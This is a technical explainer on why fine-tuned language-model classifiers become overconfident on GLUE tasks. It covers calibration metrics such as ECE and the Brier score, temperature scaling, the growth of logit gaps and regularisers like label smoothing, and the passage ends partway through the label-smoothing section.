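# Overconfidence of fine-tuned language models on GLUE classification tasks, and the regularisers proposed to correct it

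## Fine-tuning, the GLUE tasks and how calibration is measured

A language-model classifier is a pretrained language model that has been trained further to sort texts into a few fixed classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or duplicate and non-duplicate pairs of questions. It gives a probability with each answer, which people use to decide which answers to accept and which to check by hand. The probability is reliable for this purpose only if answers given at 95% are right about 95% of the time. After ordinary training, the stated probability is often higher than the rate of correct answers, a problem researchers call overconfidence.

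Some of the proposed remedies are regularisers, which are extra terms or constraints that discourage some kinds of solution during training. Researchers have compared several of them with plain fine-tuning, which uses only labelled examples and the standard loss. Much of that work uses GLUE, a collection of English sentence tasks published in 2018. The experiments date mostly from 2020 to 2025 and use models that are now old: Google's BERT (2018) and Meta's OPT (2022) and Llama 2 (2023). BERT's design has dated less than the model itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, still describes BERT's way of turning a text into class probabilities in a single pass.

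### From language model to classifier

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of text from the context on both sides, and to tell whether one passage followed another. A network whose attention runs in both directions like this is an encoder. OPT and Llama 2 are decoders, in which attention at each token covers only the text to its left, so the model can generate text one token at a time.

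Neither kind of network comes with an output for "acceptable sentence" or "duplicate question", so fine-tuning starts by adding one. BERT's input begins with a special classification token, CLS for short, and a separator token divides the two sentences when a task has two. After the last layer every token has a vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT. Devlin and colleagues multiply the CLS vector by a new matrix with one row per class. This linear head adds only 1,536 weights for a two-class task, in a network of 110 million. Its outputs are the logits, one unnormalised score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

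$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, which the formula does not limit. A gap of 0 gives each class a probability of 0.50, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.70 to the class with the larger logit, and a gap of 3.9 gives it 0.98. The larger of the two probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

A classification head on the CLS position would be useless in a decoder, because the first token cannot attend to later ones. The head goes on the last token instead, the only one that attends to the whole input. Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, attach a linear head to the last token for OPT and Llama 2, and use the CLS token for BERT. Heads differ slightly between studies. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with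 Pre-trained Language Models*, use a two-layer head, which was the default in the Hugging Face library.

Training then adjusts the head and the pretrained weights together. Devlin and colleagues ran three passes over the training data for every GLUE task. The loss for each example is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. In a two-class task, a prediction made with probability 0.98 has a loss of 0.02 if it is correct and 3.9 if it is wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But that result applies to the whole distribution of possible texts, and fine-tuning uses a finite sample, sometimes of only a few thousand examples.

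Updating all the weights of a model with seven billion parameters takes a great deal of memory, because the optimiser stores running averages of the gradient for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid most of that cost with low-rank adaptation. They leave a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, one can add the product into $W_0$ so that the classifier runs no slower than before. It follows from the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) that the number of trainable parameters per matrix is the rank times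 the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 parameters.

Such a small update does not seem to hurt accuracy on GLUE. For RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, Hu and colleagues report an average score of 87.2 with 0.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million are fine-tuned (a figure they took from earlier work). Jukić and Šnajder use LoRA with rank 8 and $\alpha = 16$ for their two largest models, Llama 2 and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, and full fine-tuning for the rest. The plain baseline for those two models is therefore LoRA with cross-entropy and no added regulariser.

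### The six binary tasks of GLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing datasets. Seven have yes-or-no answers, while STS-B requires a similarity score and MNLI has three classes. Researchers commonly drop one of the seven, WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles with only 71 development examples. Some of these reuse sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that has memorised the training data gets them wrong. The examples below for the remaining six come from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.

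- CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of sentences from books and articles on linguistics. The label records whether a sentence is grammatical English. "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose" counts as acceptable.
- SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has text from film reviews with a positive or negative label. Some training items are fragments, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units", which is negative.
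- MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, has pairs of sentences from online news. In one pair both sentences report that a man named Amrozi accused his brother, "the witness", of distorting his evidence. The wording and the order of the clauses differ slightly, but the meaning is the same, and the label is "equivalent".
- QQP, Quora Question Pairs, has pairs of questions from the website Quora. "How is the life of a math student?" appears with a question about preparing for an exam, and the label is "not duplicate".
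- QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the label records whether the sentence contains the answer. For "When did the third Digimon series begin?" the sentence describes the darker tone of the series and gives no date, so the label is "not entailment".
- RTE, Recognizing Textual Entailment, has pairs from news and Wikipedia, labelled by whether the second text follows from the first. "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" does not entail "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq".

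The sizes below are those in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

| Task | Question for the classifier | Training examples | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive? | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| MRPC | Do the sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 |
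| QQP | Do the questions mean the same? | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 |
| RTE | Does the second text follow? | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 |

QQP has nearly 150 times as many training examples as RTE, so an average over the six tasks combines results from very different amounts of training data. Some tasks also have uneven classes. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are equivalent, so a classifier that always predicted "equivalent" would be right about two-thirds of the time. In QQP, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates.

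Nearly all calibration results on GLUE come from the development sets because the test labels are private. To get a test score, a researcher uploads predictions to the benchmark's website, which returns accuracy or a similar figure for each task. Wang and colleagues limited submissions to two a day to prevent overfitting. Measuring calibration requires matching each predicted probability with its label, so outside researchers cannot do it on the test sets.

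The drawback is that researchers also use the development set to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training, and a model picked for its score on a dataset looks a little better on that dataset than it would elsewhere. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, therefore split each development set in half, one half for tuning and one for testing, and Xiao and colleagues do the same with their datasets. Jukić and Šnajder report results on the unsplit development sets. In either case, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the results are in-domain. An out-of-domain test uses examples of the same task from a different source. Desai and Durrett, for instance, train on Quora questions and also test on paraphrases from Twitter.

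### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence equals its accuracy at every level of confidence. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.80, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer at 0.80 is either right or wrong and says nothing about whether 0.80 was the proper figure.

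Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins, for example all those between 0.9 and 1.0, and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie along the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of examples.

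The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the bin sizes into account. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Papers give the result as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.074 and 7.4% are the same figure.

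A classifier might make 100 predictions, 80 at a confidence of 0.98 and 20 at 0.70, and get 72 of the first group and 13 of the second right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.064 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.064 + 0.010 = 0.074. On average this classifier's confidence is 7.4 percentage points too high.

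ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, Desai and Durrett and Xiao and colleagues use 10, and Jukić and Šnajder use 8. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so if the bins run from 0 to 1, half of them stay empty. An accurate classifier puts most of its predictions into the top bin, where slightly underconfident predictions can cancel slightly overconfident ones, because ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the absolute difference. For these reasons, and because ECE is noisy on a set as small as RTE's, small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

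### The Brier score

Many papers report a second number, the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In this formula $p_i$ is the probability of the positive class, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 if not. On a two-class task, comparing the model's confidence with whether its answer was right gives the same score, so we can compute it from the example above. Each of the 72 correct answers at 0.98 adds $0.02^2$, and each of the 8 wrong ones adds $0.98^2$. The 13 correct answers at 0.70 add $0.30^2$ each, and the 7 wrong ones add $0.70^2$ each. The total is 12.31, of which 62% comes from the 8 wrong answers at 0.98. Dividing the total by the 100 examples gives a Brier score of 0.123.

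It is tempting to read 0.123 as a measure of calibration, but most of it is something else. When all predictions in a group share the same confidence, as they do here, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

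The weight $w_m$ is the share of predictions in group $m$, and acc without a subscript is the overall accuracy, here 0.85. Reliability measures calibration by squaring the gaps, where ECE uses their absolute values, and comes to 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0056. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, and so how well confidence separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. It equals 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010 and is subtracted because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and equals 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The total, 0.0056 − 0.010 + 0.1275, is 0.123 again.

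Perfectly calibrating both groups would therefore lower the Brier score only from 0.123 to 0.1175, a fall of less than 5%. Raising accuracy from 85% to 90% would lower the uncertainty term much more, from 0.1275 to 0.09, without any improvement in calibration. ECE and the Brier score can even rank classifiers differently. A classifier that was right 85% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.85 would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.1275, slightly worse than the overconfident classifier in the example, because its confidence would not distinguish the answers more likely to be wrong.

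Jukić and Šnajder write that a lower Brier score indicates better calibration, although they note in a footnote that the score has two components, calibration and refinement (uncertainty minus resolution). When a regulariser also improves accuracy, a lower Brier score does not by itself show that calibration improved. Readers also need the ECE or the Brier score's reliability (calibration) term.

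Some authors and software packages define the Brier score as the sum of the squared differences over both classes. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the squared differences are equal and the sum is double the single-class score, or 0.246 in the example. To check which definition a package uses, one can score a classifier that always gives 0.5. It scores 0.25 under the single-class definition and 0.5 under the summed one.

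### A ceiling on the ECE of an overconfident classifier

ECE has its own link with accuracy. Suppose a classifier's confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin, which is what consistent overconfidence means. Then every difference inside the absolute value has the same sign and the bars can go:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \le 1 - \text{acc}$$

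The weighted average of the bins' confidences is the mean confidence over all predictions, and the weighted average of their accuracies is the overall accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the mean confidence minus the accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. In the example, the mean confidence is 0.924 and the accuracy is 0.85. The difference is 0.074, which is the ECE found above, and the error rate is 0.15.

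A classifier that is right 95% of the time can be as overconfident as possible, giving 1.00 to every answer, and still have an ECE of only 0.05. For one that is right 70% of the time, the same overconfidence gives an ECE of 0.30. A low ECE on an easy task such as SST-2 is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than the same figure on RTE, and any method that raises accuracy also lowers the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce. Guo and colleagues noticed that the two datasets on which they measured an ECE below 1% had error rates of only 1.98% and 2.97%. Relative to error, the miscalibration was about as large as on their other datasets, so these two were not exceptions to the general overconfidence.

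The bound no longer holds once some bins are underconfident. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of 0.35, seven times its error rate. A regulariser that lowers confidence too much can cause this. An ECE above the error rate means that at least one bin is underconfident.

### Temperature scaling

Regularisers have a cheap competitor that leaves training alone. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration, divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

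$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and pulls confidence towards an even split, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change. The best $T$ is the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training, and finding it takes a fraction of a second. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the best temperature is typically above 1, as expected for overconfident networks. For BERT on QQP, Desai and Durrett arrived at 1.34.

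In the worked example, the best temperature is about 1.76. The example fits $T$ on the same 100 predictions that it then corrects, which should not be done in practice. For the predictions with confidence 0.98, the logit gap shrinks from 3.9 to 2.2 and the confidence falls to 0.90, almost exactly the accuracy of that group. The confidence of 0.70 falls to 0.62. ECE drops from 0.074 to about 0.007, while the Brier score drops only from 0.123 to 0.118.

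In the second group, where accuracy is 0.65, answers that were slightly too confident are now slightly too cautious. This happens because the method applies one number to every prediction, and the value that fits best depends mainly on the majority of predictions and on the largest logits. A single number has often been enough on real data. Guo and colleagues tested the method on the two-class Stanford sentiment data, using an older kind of network without language-model pretraining, and ECE fell from 6.63% to 1.84%. The method cannot improve accuracy or, on a two-class task, change which answers rank as more certain. It also needs labelled examples that have not been used for training or testing, and RTE has few to spare, with only 277 development examples.

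## Why plain fine-tuning makes a classifier overconfident

The temperature that best calibrates a trained classifier is usually above 1, which means that training has left its logits too far apart. This happens in large part because moving the logits further apart keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the classifier gets its training examples right.

### Why the logits keep growing

In a two-class task, let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The loss on one example depends only on this gap:

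$$-\ln p_y = \ln\left(1 + e^{-g}\right)$$

An answer is right when $g$ is positive. If fine-tuning has made every training answer right, multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 widens every gap, so the loss falls on every example even though no answer changes. Scaling up the weights of the linear head is enough to do this. A gap of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.881 and a loss of 0.127. Tripling the logits gives a gap of 6, a probability of 0.9975 and a loss of 0.0025. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that no finite weights minimise cross-entropy on data that a classifier can separate perfectly, so the weights have to grow without limit to bring the loss to zero.

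On new text some answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers with a given gap are right, and $g$ now stands for the gap in favour of the predicted class, the average loss is

$$0.9\ln\left(1+e^{-g}\right) + 0.1\ln\left(1+e^{g}\right),$$

which is lowest when the confidence is exactly 0.9. That happens at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss (all answers right) | Test loss (90% right) | Confidence minus test accuracy |
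|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | −0.169 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 | −0.019 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | +0.082 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.602 | +0.098 |

As the gap between the logits grows from 2.2 to 6, the training loss falls almost to zero and the test loss nearly doubles. Only the training loss affects the weights, so nothing in plain fine-tuning stops the gap from growing past 2.2.

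The logit gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size $1-p_y$, which falls from 0.119 at a gap of 2 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. A short fine-tuning run therefore leaves the weights far from infinite, but a gap of 5 is enough to put confidence above 0.99. How large the gap becomes depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this in an image classifier. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average test loss began to rise after pass 150 because the loss on misclassified images grew, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The arithmetic above shows the same pattern. As the gap grows from 2 to 6, the loss on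 a right answer drops from 0.127 to 0.0025, while the loss on a wrong one climbs from 2.1 to 6.0.

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared the size of the last-layer weights in the cross-entropy network with those in networks trained on focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already predicts confidently. The cross-entropy network's weights were smaller at first but became larger than the others' between passes 150 and 250, around the time its calibration got worse. This fits the argument well, although the network was not pretrained and was trained for far longer than in any normal fine-tuning run.

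### Why small tasks suffer most

The clearest evidence on GLUE is a baseline in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposes an energy-based regulariser and compares it with plain fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), reporting accuracy and ECE for each task on half of its development set.

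An overconfident classifier's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so dividing ECE by the error rate shows how much of the possible overconfidence is present. The ratio is 0 for a calibrated classifier and 1 for one that gives every answer a confidence of 1. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Task | Training examples | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate | Implied mean confidence |
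|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 2,490 | 0.276 | 0.279 | 1.01 | about 1 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.86 | 0.992 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.61 | 0.972 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 0.35 | 0.938 |

The ratio falls steadily as the training set grows. On RTE and MRPC the model seems almost always to be nearly fully confident, even though it gets more than a quarter of the RTE answers wrong. This is an inference from the ratios, because He and colleagues plot the spread of confidence only for QNLI and SST-2. CoLA is missing from the table because they report a correlation coefficient for it instead of accuracy.

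RTE's ratio is slightly above 1, so at least one bin must be underconfident. This can easily happen with only about 138 test examples. A single correct answer with a confidence of 0.70, alone in its bin, adds 0.002 to the ECE and nothing to the error rate.

The model's implied confidence is nearly identical on RTE, MRPC and SST-2. SST-2's ECE is less than a fifth of RTE's almost entirely because the model is right more often on SST-2. Its confidence can be just as high when it misclassifies a film review. For example, the baseline gave a probability of 0.994 to the wrong class for a sarcastic line about a film so slow that it stops time.

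The logit argument explains why the size of the training set should matter. A network with 125 million weights can memorise 2,490 sentence pairs in a few passes, after which further training mostly widens the logit gaps. With 363,846 pairs, every example in the first pass is new to the model. If it answers one wrongly with a gap of 6, the loss on that example is 6.0, and the update narrows the gap. The training loss during that pass is in effect a test loss, with the same optimal gap of ln 9 when 90% of the answers are right. Later passes repeat the same pairs, so they limit the gaps less, which may be why even QQP's ratio is well above 0.

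Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested the effect of data directly. They trained image networks from scratch to tell cars from trucks, using fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images for 100 passes, and found that the final test ECE rose in line with the test error. When a network received fresh images on every pass, its ECE stayed low throughout training, even while its error was still high. They add that if a network can fit all its training data, then with unlimited training its test ECE converges to its test error, so the ratio of the two approaches 1. Fine-tuned models already reach this ratio on RTE and MRPC.

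They also found that ECE on the training data stayed close to zero. A classifier that gets every training example right at a confidence of 0.99 is almost perfectly calibrated on that data, so measuring ECE there does not reveal its overconfidence on new examples. In He and colleagues' experiments, a temperature fitted on the training set lowered RTE's ECE only from 0.279 to 0.275.

Two other GLUE tasks show that training-set size does not fully explain overconfidence. WNLI has even fewer training examples than RTE, yet the baseline's ECE there is 0.058 against an error rate of 0.429, a ratio of 0.14. The model reached 57% accuracy on a task designed to defeat memorisation, so it probably never fitted the training data, and the logit argument applies only once a model has done so. MNLI is more overconfident than its size would suggest. It has more training pairs than QQP, but its ECE of 0.067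 is about 81% of what a fully confident model would have. (He and colleagues average ECE over the classes, so with three classes full confidence gives an ECE of two-thirds of the error rate.) Tasks also differ in difficulty and label quality, and we cannot separate those influences from the effect of size using only five tasks that follow the expected order.

### How confidence moves during fine-tuning

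The ratios describe models at the end of training. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy, confidence and ECE at intervals during fine-tuning. It used RoBERTa-base and T5-base, an encoder-decoder model from Google, on SST-2, MNLI and two topic-classification datasets. Each model filled a blank in a template such as "It was ___", choosing between "good" and "bad", instead of using a new classification head. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. Separate runs varied the number of training examples, the number of trainable parameters, the size of the model and whether it had been pretrained.

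They describe two phases. In the first, which they call under-fitted, accuracy and confidence rise at different speeds, so ECE goes up and down depending on which is ahead. In the second, over-fitted, accuracy hardly changes while confidence keeps rising, and ECE rises with it. Average confidence in wrong answers rises through both phases.

Their figures for finished models show where this leads. On Civil Comments, a two-class task of spotting toxic comments with 48,000 training examples, plain fine-tuning gave these results:

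| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-base | 86.9% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| T5-base | 86.1% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 82.1% |

RoBERTa is overconfident here because its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 11 points. Chen and colleagues go too far in treating high confidence in wrong answers as miscalibration in its own right. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence in its wrong answers is also 0.95. RoBERTa's confidence would still be a poor guide to which comments need checking by hand, since even its wrong answers average 92.9% (last column).

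They also tested their sentiment classifiers on strings of 20 random words, which have no sentiment to classify. RoBERTa, trained on SST-2, had a mean confidence of 96.3% on these strings, compared with 98.3% on film reviews. T5's confidence fell further, from 98.0% to 84.5%. RoBERTa, at least, produces large logits even on text that doesn't resemble its training data.

A method that trains few parameters can still produce an overconfident classifier if it has enough capacity to fit the data, which matters for LoRA. Chen and colleagues found this with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model. As they made the adapters wider, accuracy stayed flat while confidence and ECE rose. With soft prompts, which train only a handful of artificial input tokens, accuracy and confidence rose together and ECE fell.

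Other experiments also show the second phase. When He and colleagues fine-tuned their RoBERTa baseline for more steps, ECE got worse with little or no gain in accuracy. The pattern also extends beyond the small encoders of 2018 and 2019. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a much larger model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on multiple-choice science questions. ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

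If the logit argument is correct, confidence should rise while accuracy stays flat, but this pattern could also have other causes, such as the loss of useful pretrained features during fine-tuning.

### Whether overparameterisation is necessary

The argument so far relies on a network large enough to fit its whole training set. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of model size by varying the depth and width of ResNets on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. ECE grew substantially with capacity, even where the error rate fell. They gave the same explanation as above, that once the network classifies almost all its training data correctly, only higher confidence can lower the loss further. They said they could not claim causality, and even their smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

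For language models, the effect of size is less consistent. Xiao and colleagues compared base and large versions of five encoders. In-domain, the large versions had slightly higher ECE on two of three tasks and clearly lower ECE on the third, which was choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because a larger model lowers ECE where it brings a real gain in accuracy and raises it where accuracy has already levelled off.

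A model doesn't have to be oversized to be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) analysed logistic regression, which is a linear head on fixed features, under favourable conditions where the labels come from a logistic model and there are many more examples ($n$) than weights ($d$). They proved that in the limit of large $n$ and $d$, when the ratio $d/n$ is small, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

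The proof rests on an exact formula. Let $w_\star$ be the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the fitted ones and $\theta$ the angle between them. With normally distributed inputs, the share of positive labels among examples to which the classifier gives probability $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right],$$

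where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With a finite sample the fitted direction is always somewhat off, which shrinks the first term and adds noise through the second. Both effects pull the true rate back towards one half, while the stated probability stays at $p$. If the true weights have length 1 and the fitted weights have the right length but point 26 degrees away from them, about 87% of the answers given at 0.90 are right. If the fitted weights are also 20% too long, the figure is about 83%.

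Bai and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The classifier was overconfident every time, and more so with fewer examples. It was also overconfident on photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features, where the assumptions of the proof do not hold. However, they also constructed a counterexample, a replacement for the logistic function that makes the fitted classifier underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

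Training only a linear head on 768 fixed features would give a ratio $d/n$ of about 0.31 on RTE, slightly above the largest value in the simulations, and 0.002 on QQP. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base trains about 50,000 weights per RTE example, so the theorem does not directly apply. Overparameterisation worsens overconfidence because it allows a perfect fit to the training data, which leaves the weights without a finite optimum.

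Both papers support penalising large weights. Bai and colleagues note that an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, generally reduces the calibration error in their model if it shortens $\hat{w}$ without worsening its direction. They expect that the best penalty strength for calibration may differ from the best for accuracy. Guo and colleagues had already seen this on CIFAR-100, where calibration kept improving with more weight decay, a closely related penalty, well after accuracy had peaked.

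### When cross-entropy gives calibrated probabilities

A serious objection is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so minimising it should not make a classifier overconfident.

One reason is that a model may be unable to represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input variable. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but the logistic regression with the lowest possible loss is badly miscalibrated, even with unlimited data.

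Błasiok and colleagues then prove that a weaker condition is sufficient. With a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose the answers it gives with probability 0.98 are right 90% of the time. Replacing 0.98 with 0.90 lowers the average loss on those answers from 0.41 to 0.33. A deep network can easily learn such a correction, and they argue that a well-trained one probably has.

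The condition applies to the loss on new data, but training minimises the loss on the training set. The two losses are nearly the same when a model sees a huge amount of text once, as large language models do in pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that models that have only been pretrained are well calibrated on question answering if they answer without first writing out their reasoning. On RTE the two losses are far apart. Lowering the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.90 would raise the training loss, because nearly all its answers at 0.98 on the training set are right.

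The proper-loss argument holds while the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new text, which covers the first pass over a large dataset and the early part of most fine-tuning runs. The logit-growth argument applies once the classifier has fitted its training examples and training continues. Held-out loss falls in the first regime and rises in the second, so it can be used to tell which regime a run is in. Fine-tuning on QQP stays in the first regime longer than fine-tuning on RTE, but not for the whole run: Desai and Durrett's best temperature for BERT on QQP was still 1.34.

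Training with a proper loss still helps calibration somewhat. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Reinforcement learning tended to give higher accuracy but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave better calibration.

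One remedy is to stop training when the held-out loss is lowest. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that this works in a simple case, logistic regression with more weights than examples. Stopping at the right time brings the loss on new data close to the best achievable, while training to convergence makes it grow without bound.

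Early stopping can reduce accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' networks, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising. Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE improved calibration but significantly raised test error. Xie and colleagues try to avoid this loss of accuracy by saving a copy of the model from the early, well-calibrated stage, then restarting training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. They report better calibration than earlier methods on eight image and language models.

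## Label smoothing and mixup

When every training label puts a probability of 1 on one class, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. One remedy is to change the labels. Label smoothing lowers the 1 to about 0.9 on every example, while mixup blends pairs of examples and their labels.

### How label smoothing limits the logit gap

Label smoothing moves a fixed share α of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Desai and Durrett divide α equally among the other classes, so with two classes and α = 0.1 the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss on a training example has the same formula as the average test loss of a classifier that is right 90% of the time, so it is lowest at a logit gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. At a gap of 6, plain cross-entropy still falls as the gap widens, with a slope of −0.0025. The smoothed loss has a slope of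 +0.0975 there, so training narrows the gap.

Other papers, such as *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), mix the label with a uniform distribution over all the classes, including the correct one. With two classes, a smoothing rate of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05 and an ideal logit gap of ln 19, about 2.9. "Label smoothing of 0.1" can therefore mean a target confidence of either 0.90 or 0.95.

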